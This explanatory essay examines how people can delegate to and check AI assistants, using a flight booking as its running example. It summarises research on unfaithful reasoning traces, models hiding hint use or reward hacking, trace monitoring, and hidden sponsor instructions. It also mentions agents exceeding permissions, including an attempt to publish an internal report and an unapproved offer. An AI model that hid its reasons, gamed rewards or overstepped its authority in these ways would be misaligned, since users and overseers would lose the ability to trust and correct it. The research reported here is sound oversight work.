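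People are much more critical when the question is bigger. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but they also concern something the user understands and cares about. A traveller asked to allow the twenty-third click on an airline's website has no idea what would be a reason to refuse, but she can judge "direct flight, lands 2:00 p.m., $420, no refund" very well. Asking only before risky actions reduces the number of questions but doesn't guarantee good answers. In August 2025, Anthropic's browser agent already asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, but Willison (2025) still thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about its security risks.

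Limits set in advance avoid some of these problems. The user chooses them once, when she is paying attention, and they still apply when she is tired. If software outside the model enforces them, they also remain in force after compaction. But they need upkeep. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from anything it could damage as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. A limit can also stop the assistant from acting in an emergency that nobody foresaw, as the $300 cap would on Friday night.

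People also loosen their limits. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

A third approach is an automatic checker, a separate AI system that examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload to a company drive had failed. But it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the user also has to trust another system that she can't inspect.

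For a single flight, the traveller could give the assistant a virtual card that works once and only up to $450, let it read her calendar but not send anything, and approve the purchase after it shows her the airline, times, total price and refund terms. She would answer one question instead of forty. This arrangement would also prevent a disaster like Yue's, because the assistant could not delete or send anything.

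### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes a more general test. Its five conditions, which are separate from the law's duties for human agents, concern whether people who hand work to an AI system can still supervise, revise and judge it.

The first condition is authorization. The user must decide which activities she hands over and be able to take them back. Agreeing to a company's general terms isn't enough. "Book me a flight home that arrives before Saturday's recital" clearly authorizes a purchase but leaves open whether the assistant may also use her air miles or move her Saturday dentist's appointment. Mateescu counts it as a failure when authority comes from a default setting. The automatic checker may not meet this standard, because Anthropic made it the default for new sessions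 on several of its plans. By the company's figures, the new default is safer than the old one, but a user who never opens her settings now delegates more than she did before without having decided to.

Her sentence doesn't meet the second condition, bounded scope, because it sets no maximum price. An assistant could have bought a $1,900 ticket without violating her instruction. The virtual card's $450 limit fixes this.

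Contestability means that the user can interrupt, revise or reverse what the assistant does. Yue could do none of these from her phone. A traveller can object after the assistant buys a refundable ticket, but if the ticket is non-refundable, her only real chance to object is before the purchase, so the assistant needs to get her approval first.

Mateescu also requires that delegation preserve people's practical capacities, since those who stop doing a task may lose the ability to supervise it. This condition is the most open to dispute. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but a survey can't show which caused which. People also often give up skills without harm. A traveller who has forgotten how to search for fares has lost little if she never wanted to do it again. It is more convincing to require only that people keep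 enough knowledge to notice a bad result. The traveller, for example, would need a rough idea of what the flight usually costs.

The remaining condition, intelligible oversight, is that she can reconstruct what the assistant did, under what authority and why. A log can show her that it searched two databases, held a seat for ten minutes and paid $420. Why it chose that flight is harder to record, because the same model generates the explanation she reads, which may not reflect the actual reason.

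## What an assistant's stated reasons can show

If the traveller asks her assistant why it booked the $420 flight, it will almost always give a sensible answer. It might say that the flight is direct and lands four hours before the recital. Both facts may be true without being the reasons it chose that flight.

### Five kinds of transparency

Companies and researchers use the word "transparency" for several different things, each of which could answer a different question about the booking.

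| Kind | What the traveller might see | What it could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation given afterwards | A sentence noting that the flight is direct and lands in good time | Whether there is a case for this flight |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote while it compared flights | Which considerations came up in the comparison |
| Record of actions | Two fare searches, a ten-minute hold on a seat and a payment of $420 | What the assistant did, and perhaps which flights it found |
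| Cited sources | A link to the airline's timetable | Whether the arrival time is right |
| Disclosure of interests | A note that the airline pays the booking site a commission | Who gains if she takes this flight |

The model generates both the explanation and the trace, so their value depends on how well they match what decided the outcome. The software around the model can record its actions without the model's help. But if the assistant writes the account of what it did, the traveller is reading another explanation, which may not match what happened.

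### The missing premise

People who are won over by an assistant's explanation seem to reason roughly like this:

1. The assistant shows the reasons for its choice.
2. Those reasons are good.
3. So its user can trust the choice.

The argument also requires that the reasons shown are the ones that produced the choice, which researchers call faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a reasoning trace as faithful when whatever matters in the request reaches the answer through the trace. Otherwise, the request affects the answer directly, and the trace may look sensible without having produced the answer.

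An assistant's stated reasons can be good ones even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. The traveller can confirm on the airline's website that the flight is direct and lands at 2:00 p.m., and these are good reasons to take it whatever happened inside the model. Similarly, a salesman on commission can give a sound argument. But if the assistant adds that it found nothing better, the traveller can't confirm that without repeating the search, so she depends on the assistant having searched for what it claims.

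Faithfulness also matters for her next booking. If the assistant chose this flight for its arrival time, it will probably give arrival times the same weight again. But if it chose the flight because a system prompt favours the airline, the reason it gave her won't help her predict what it will do next time.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't reliably read a model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they change something in the question and check whether the model mentions it in its stated reasons. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

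A typical test now runs as follows:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question and picks B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If it now picks D, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer. They measured the faithfulness rate, which is how often a trace mentions a hint that influenced the answer. It was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long and detailed trace is not a sign of faithfulness. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time. That should worry users,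 since a provider could also train a model to prefer certain sellers.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found that they acknowledged hints more often. Over 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the models acknowledged it in their traces 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

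The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the hint about the professor, counting any matching phrase gave a rate of 97.3%, while using an AI judge to check whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion gave 53.9%. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for the answer. A trace could mislead a traveller in the same way if it mentioned that an airline was a partner but gave legroom as the reason for choosing it.

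In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the question asked for one option, so the answers were short and left most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

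These tests may make models look somewhat less faithful than they are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Some of the answers that Young counted as influenced by the hint may therefore have changed by chance, in which case a trace that left out the hint would be accurate.

Hint tests also detect only one kind of unfaithful trace, which justifies an answer the model had already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two others. A model may need to write the trace to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the calculation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers test for the first by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes as it should, and for the second by rewording the trace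 and checking whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results for all three problems.

Altering a reasoning trace often changes the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into the traces of three models. An item that had appeared in over 99% of the models' answers then appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers. So a trace can help produce an answer and still omit other things that influenced it.

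### Changing the case

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a fact in the case. If a model's stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, it should be less likely to give that diagnosis to a younger patient who is otherwise the same. A faithful explanation should therefore help readers predict how the model will treat similar cases.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help predict their answers, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from health and business. Five AI models, some of them among the 18, tried to predict each answer with and without the explanation. Explanations from all 18 models helped, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without an explanation and perfect accuracy. For example, a predictor that was right 70% of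 the time without an explanation and 79% with one would have closed 30% of the gap.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own reasons that outsiders lack.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

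An assistant's explanation is therefore some evidence of how it chooses. If it tells a traveller that it put arrival time first, the traveller can be slightly more confident that it will do so again. But even the most informative explanations in this study left almost two thirds of the gap open.

### Catching misconduct and explaining a choice

A trace can expose serious misconduct even when it doesn't fully explain a choice. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists cases in which monitoring of traces caught models deliberately inventing facts, cheating to earn rewards in training, and scheming. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes such monitoring would probably have caught its agents' activity in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitoring had been running at the time.

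Traces work better for this because complicated misconduct takes many steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model has to use a readable trace as working memory on hard enough tasks. On this view, researchers have overstated how unfaithful traces are because they often test tasks that a model could do without one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them, but can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer.

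If so, traces are least informative about the kind of bias the traveller has most reason to fear. An assistant has to work through a plan to break into a website, and the plan will probably show up in its trace, but it can prefer one airline to another without working through anything.

An error in a reasoning trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a user who rejects every answer with a flawed trace will reject some correct ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid steps, especially on harder problems.

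Traces from some of the newest models are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. Monitors given the trace did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers, but Astra's traces helped less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces were mostly shorter, with less of the evidence the monitor needed, and some were almost empty.

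In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, yet even its longer traces contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, Astra cited the planted material in its final answers to those questions more often than its predecessor did. This is good for ordinary users, who mostly read final answers.

The other two companies report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its traces are still readable. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

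### What users are shown

Most users never see the trace itself. Anthropic tells developers that the text they can display is "never the raw chain of thought" (chain of thought is the usual technical name for a trace). The text is a summary, and a setting can omit it, so a travel site built on Claude might show its customers no reasoning at all. An earlier version of this guidance said that a different model writes the summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google also seem to show summaries, while DeepSeek R1 makes the full trace available.

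Companies have reasons to withhold full traces. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could use them to train their own models, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that isn't in the final answer. They recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers. But this means a traveller who opens the reasoning panel is reading one model's summary of another model's trace. If a commission is missing from the summary, she can't tell whether it was also missing from the trace.

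### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the reader make better decisions, and older research is not encouraging. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found much the same with language models. Blanchard and colleagues add that people who got explanations asked fewer follow-up questions and thought the answers were better.

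Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The answers were to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. Each group of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

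| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell good answers from bad ones. These conclusions are stronger than their figures support. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw it judged slightly better. Only the one-sided argument raised both rates, and it raised acceptance of wrong answers by just 4 points.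 Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points, including the advantage of two-sided arguments in catching wrong answers, could easily be chance.

People rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they couldn't be a record of how the first model reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of those judgements were right.

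### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations have such a poor record because they rarely let people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation that draws the route through a maze is easy to check, since a wrong route has to cross a wall. The study found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice easier than solving the maze alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise reports that people can be less likely to overrely when checking is more worthwhile.

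This may explain why explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. A typical LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, chose participants who knew some physics but not enough to verify the answers to such hard problems. Even with explanations, the LSAT participants recovered from fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

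In the earlier booking example, with an error rate of 2%, a ten-minute check was worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $185. If the assistant links each claim to the right line of the airline's page, the check might take one minute. It would then be worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $18.50.

A fluent explanation with nothing to check can make a person trust the assistant more without making its work more reliable. Suppose it leads her to believe that the error rate for a booking is 0.5% when it is still 2%. She will now skip the ten-minute check unless an error would cost at least about $740.

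### What the traveller can check

The traveller can check specific claims in an explanation, such as the arrival time or the length of a connection, but not a vague one like "best overall value". She also can't check a summary of the assistant's reasoning, because she has no record of that reasoning to compare it with.

Sources are useful if she opens them. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers by making answers easier to check. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research finding that citations can also raise trust when they barely support the claim. A link to the airline's home page looks much like a link to its timetable, so someone who opens neither may find them equally reassuring.

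A person's confidence that she has checked an assistant's work is poor evidence that she has. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. About 53% described running the code, and 3% mentioned automated tests. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to how they had checked. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

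A company's disclosure of its interests is more informative when it works against the company. If a booking site admits that it earns 10% of every ticket, a traveller can believe it, since the site has little reason to invent this, and she knows to look for cheaper flights. If the site promises that nobody pays for placement, she has to take its word, because a dishonest site would make the same promise.

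Of these, only a record of actions could reveal the omission, and only if it includes the search results. Recording that the assistant searched two databases shows that it did some work. A list of all thirty flights, with prices and arrival times, would let the traveller sort by price and find the $240 direct flight in a minute. It wouldn't show why the assistant passed over that flight, or include flights missing from the databases.

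## How an individual can test an assistant

A traveller looking at one proposed flight, like a juror listening to two engineers argue about why a bridge fell, doesn't know enough to judge the matter itself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, but Goldman thought that novices can often do better.

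### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals by third parties, including degrees and licences.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

The traveller can easily get arguments from the assistant, but they are of little use here. Goldman acknowledges that a novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but says she can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He warns, though, that quick, smooth replies can make someone seem better informed than they are. Language models write smoothly even when they are wrong, and the reasons an assistant gives may not be what produced its choice.

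A person can ask another assistant the same question and see whether the answers agree. For third-party appraisals, she has to rely on published tests, which may not cover the version she uses. She can't see what the system prompt contains, but she can find out how the company earns its money, and this is worth doing. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

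Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because many expert answers that a novice can't judge at first become easy to check later. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, the traveller can't tell on Tuesday whether 35 minutes is enough to change planes, but she will find out when she flies on Saturday. She won't learn from the trip, however, that the assistant left out a $240 flight.

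In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use Goldman's list where they need it most. A well-prepared industry spokesman can out-argue a real climate scientist, and it takes expertise to judge whether scientists who agree reached their views independently. Levy concludes that people use these criteria only to extend their existing trust to new sources. This describes the traveller quite well, but it does her no harm because she already trusts the airline's timetable and can use it to test the assistant. His objection is more serious when she has no trusted source to start from, as with a legal argument she can't follow.

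### Jobs she has already done

The simplest test is to give the assistant a job whose answer the person already knows. Suppose the traveller has spent an hour searching for a flight to her sister's and has found the one she wants. Before she books it, she opens a new conversation, describes the trip and asks for a recommendation. She shouldn't mention the flight she found, because an assistant that tends to agree with its users may simply praise it. She then checks whether the assistant found her flight or a better one, and whether the times and price are right. Because she has done the full search, this test can reveal a flight the assistant missed, which very few other tests can. She should run the test on the same evening as her own search, since fares change.

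It also helps to ask for details that can be looked up exactly. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven models against each user's drivetrain or transmission requirement. Even with official vehicle records, they could settle only 390 cases, and in 356 of those the car met the requirement. Many of the other answers didn't identify the exact version of the car. Headphones were much easier to check, and the researchers confirmed the required type of connection in 795 of 924 answers. A traveller who asks for the flight number, date and refund terms can check them just as easily, but if she asks for "a convenient evening flight", she may not be able to tell whether she got one.

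One success is weak evidence that an assistant can be left to work alone, especially when it takes actions as well as answering questions. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, running each task three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, a network broadcast had displaced a local television show. The agent handled everything correctly on one run, but on the other two it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hadn't approved.

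### How many checks are enough

A user can build up a track record for an assistant by spot-checking its answers on real work. These checks measure reliability only if she chooses which answers to check at random. If she looks up only the answers that seem odd, she will miss the wrong ones that look normal. She could instead roll a die after each answer and check it whenever she gets a six.

The figures that follow are this text's own arithmetic. If an assistant gets a share p of its answers wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is

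(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a person makes n random checks and finds no faults, she can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n clean checks less than 5% of the time. After ten clean checks, which would satisfy most people, the fault rate could still be as high as about 26%. Sixty clean checks lower that limit to 5%, and 300 lower it to 1%. If one of the sixty checks finds a fault, the limit is about 8% instead of 5%.

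To show that an assistant gets no more than 2% of bookings wrong, a person would need to check about 150 bookings and find no errors. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours, and few people make 150 bookings in a decade. So an individual can show that an assistant has a low error rate on quick, frequent tasks, such as reading times off a web page, but hardly ever on large purchases.

The arithmetic also assumes that a check always catches a fault. If her checks catch only half the faults, the upper limit on the fault rate after sixty clean checks is 10%, not 5%. If they catch 9%, the estimate for one clinician working with AI, the assistant could be wrong more than half the time even after sixty clean checks.

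### Asking the same question again

Repeating a request takes almost no effort. The traveller should do it in a new conversation with memory switched off, because otherwise the model receives its first answer along with the question. She should also stop each attempt when the assistant proposes a ticket, so that it doesn't buy one every time.

In a September 2026 audit, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. They took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed into chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview. They also sent each question three times through the developer interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, which programmers use to build the models into their own software. These 1,755 attempts produced 1,536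 responses. The table covers the three consumer products. Overlap is the number of products (or source websites) that appeared in both of two answers, divided by the number that appeared in at least one.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in products between repeats | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in source websites between repeats | 26% | 30% | 46% |
| Answers that stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
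| Answers that called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

At 18% overlap, two lists of five products would share only one or two. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. They also counted every product an answer named, so the top recommendation may have been steadier than the rest of the list. Still, the assistant that most often wrote "my pick" was also the least consistent in what it listed. A shopper who sees one confident answer cannot tell that the same question would have produced a largely different list an hour later.

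Dozens of headphones would suit most people equally well, so it does little harm if an assistant recommends different good ones each time. It matters more if the traveller's assistant proposes the direct flight on one run and the tight connection on the next. Either the choice is close or the assistant gives her recital different weight each time, and in both cases she should choose for herself. Some of the variation may also come from her wording. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that how consistently an agent completes a task depends partly on how clearly the task is specified. If the proposals differ, she could add a maximum price and a latest arrival time and try again.

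Even when the answers agree, they can be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer each question 50 times. On 77% of a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, compared with 52% of all the questions, so agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and agreement was a somewhat better sign in other models, though still a weak one. Repeating a question may also fail to reveal that an assistant has been steered. If the system prompt of the traveller's assistant favours an airline, that prompt is there on every run, so the answers may be perfectly consistent.

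### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

Steering is easier to detect when only one thing changes. The traveller describes two flights with the same price, times and baggage rules but different airlines, and asks which she should take. She does this ten times, each in a new conversation, and swaps the order of the flights in half of them because some models favour whichever option comes first. When Hallak and colleagues showed the small model Llama-8B two cars in both orders, it chose the first-listed car both times in 26% of trials.

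An assistant with no preference between two airlines has about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of picking a given one at least nine times out of ten. If the traveller didn't name an airline beforehand and would count nine or more picks of either one, the chance is about 2%. She should decide in advance what she is testing. Even if she names an airline beforehand each time, testing ten pairs gives her about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

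A lopsided count shows a preference but not its cause, which could be a commission, planted web pages or the airline's fame. The preference costs her nothing when the two flights are identical. To see whether it could cost her money, she can raise the price of the favoured flight by $20, then $50, then $100, and note when the assistant recommends the other one. If it switches at $20, the preference hardly matters. If it still recommends the favoured flight at $100 more, she has a good reason to use a different assistant, whatever the cause.

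She can test for the effect of apparent wealth in the same way, by mentioning a job as a surgeon in one version of a request and a job in a fast-food restaurant in the other. She would probably miss the average gap of 15.5 points that Wu and colleagues found between well-off and poorer customers, because she would need roughly 160 requests of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 62 points would probably show up with ten requests of each kind.

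An assistant's answers can vary even when the same request is repeated, so any change has to be larger than that variation to count. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations many times as the same kind of customer and many times as different kinds. Two sets of recommendations overlapped by 42% to 51% with the same customer, depending on the model, and by 22% to 35% with different customers. Without the plain repeats, the researchers might have attributed all of the difference to the customer's identity. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, uses another helpful control by comparing sales phrases such as "Only 5 left in stock" with sentences that should make no difference, such as one about a barcode on the packaging.

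The detail also has to be irrelevant to the request. Jack and colleagues' customers included the founder of a tiny company and a vice-president of a huge one, who may well need different software. A surgeon may reasonably pay more for a direct flight, but she has no reason to pay more than anyone else for the same flight.

The main weakness of swap tests is that the traveller supplies the options herself. An assistant that treats two invented flights fairly could still favour a sponsor when it searches a real database.

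### A table before any recommendation

One request both tests for steering and protects against it. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, in which a hidden instruction favoured expensive sponsored flights, and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table gives the share of replies that still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
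|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The result hardly depended on which AI model judged the replies. With the table request, eleven of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight at most 1% of the time, and IBM's Granite did so 8% of the time. The request also worked better than anything the researchers tried on the company's side. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut it to zero. The zero for the two OpenAI models comes from 200 trials, so by the rule of 3/n their true rate could be as high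 as 1.5%.

It is less clear how much the table itself helped. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone was nearly as effective. Nobody tested the table without the rule. The rule could also give the traveller a bad flight, because the cheapest one that lands before the recital might leave her only 35 minutes to change planes. She would do better to replace it with her own rule, such as "direct, landing by three, and then the cheapest", or to ask only for the table and choose from it herself.

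The experiment was also easier than a real search. The model had only two flights, both already in its input, so it had little opportunity to leave one out. With thirty flights in a real database, an assistant can produce a neat, accurate table that still leaves some out. Asking for a table of every option still helps, because the $240 flight is hard to overlook if the table includes it, and the user has reason to be suspicious if the table lists only three flights.

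When users were short of money for rent or medicine, nearly all the models promoted payday lenders. Maier and colleagues argue that neither comparison nor better-informed users would solve this, because a person in this position can't shop around. The only protection left, they argue, is training the model to refuse such promotions. They didn't try the four requests on this case, but their argument is convincing. A table of three payday lenders would help someone find the least bad loan, when she may need a payment plan with her landlord instead. She could ask for options other than loans, but a frightened person with rent due tomorrow is unlikely to think of it, and the people who most need to ask probably don't know to.

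### A second assistant

Asking an assistant from another provider is the closest equivalent to Goldman's test of whether other experts agree. Goldman warns that the number of people who agree is not evidence by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them adds no evidence that he is right. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

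Language models meet this condition only in part. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where chance alone would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

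Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this costs. If two assistants accept a false claim with probabilities p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept it = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose each of two assistants accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family, which would raise that share to 3.3% and 4.2%. A second assistant would therefore catch about two thirds of the false claims that the first one accepts, which makes it well worth using, but choosing it from a different family would add little. The benefit of using different families was just as small in their tests, where pairs from different families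 both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. Another way of reading the models' verdicts reversed that order. They studied open-weight models judging simple statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Assistants that search the web might share fewer errors because they consult different pages. In the September audit, ChatGPT and Gemini had on average only 5.4% of their source websites in common for the same question.

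Goldman's condition also suggests that the traveller should give the second assistant the original request without the first one's answer, so that it can't simply follow that answer. Having it review finished work seems to be a poor substitute. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade completed workdays without the checklist, four missed more than half of the failures.

A second provider is more useful for catching a disloyal assistant than these error rates suggest. Two models may make the same mistake about baggage limits because they were trained on the same web pages, but an airline that pays one provider may not pay the other. The traveller doesn't have to trust the second assistant either, because if it finds the $240 direct flight, she can check it on the airline's page. If it finds nothing better, she has learned less, since both assistants may use the same fare database.

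Disagreement about products is harder to interpret. When the same question was repeated, ChatGPT's lists differed from each other about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. If two assistants name different headphones, a person should ask each one again and see whether its answer changes before drawing a conclusion from the difference.

People seldom ask someone else to check an assistant's work. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers who used AI to write code, only 2% mentioned having another person review the code.

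### Faults that these tests miss

A small sample will often miss rare but serious mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes a $2,000 mistake in one of every 200 bookings, on average. The average loss is $10 a booking, but a user who checks sixty bookings has a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. She can't fix this with a few more checks. A spending cap or a refundable ticket protects her better, because it limits the loss from mistakes she has never seen.

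A test result also goes out of date. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than in the original experiment, and they suspect the company had changed the model behind the name, which they call "a moving target". Someone who books twenty trips a year needs three years to collect sixty checks, and by then the model behind her assistant may have changed several times. She can keep five or six old requests with known answers and run them again after each announced update. That would reveal a large decline but not a small one, and it won't help with updates she never hears about.

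An assistant may also behave differently in a test than in real use. A model might treat two invented flights as a puzzle, or a company might apply its commercial rules only to customers who are logged in and ready to pay. The September audit shows that the route to a model can matter. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to the consumer product and the developer interface moments apart. The two answers shared only 12.0% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, and 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs shared none. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, since repeats within the consumer products shared only 26% and 30% of their sources. This comparison also covered sources, not products, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both routes led to the same ChatGPT model. Still, the results are a reason for caution about published tests, many of which, including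 Maier and colleagues', use the developer interface.

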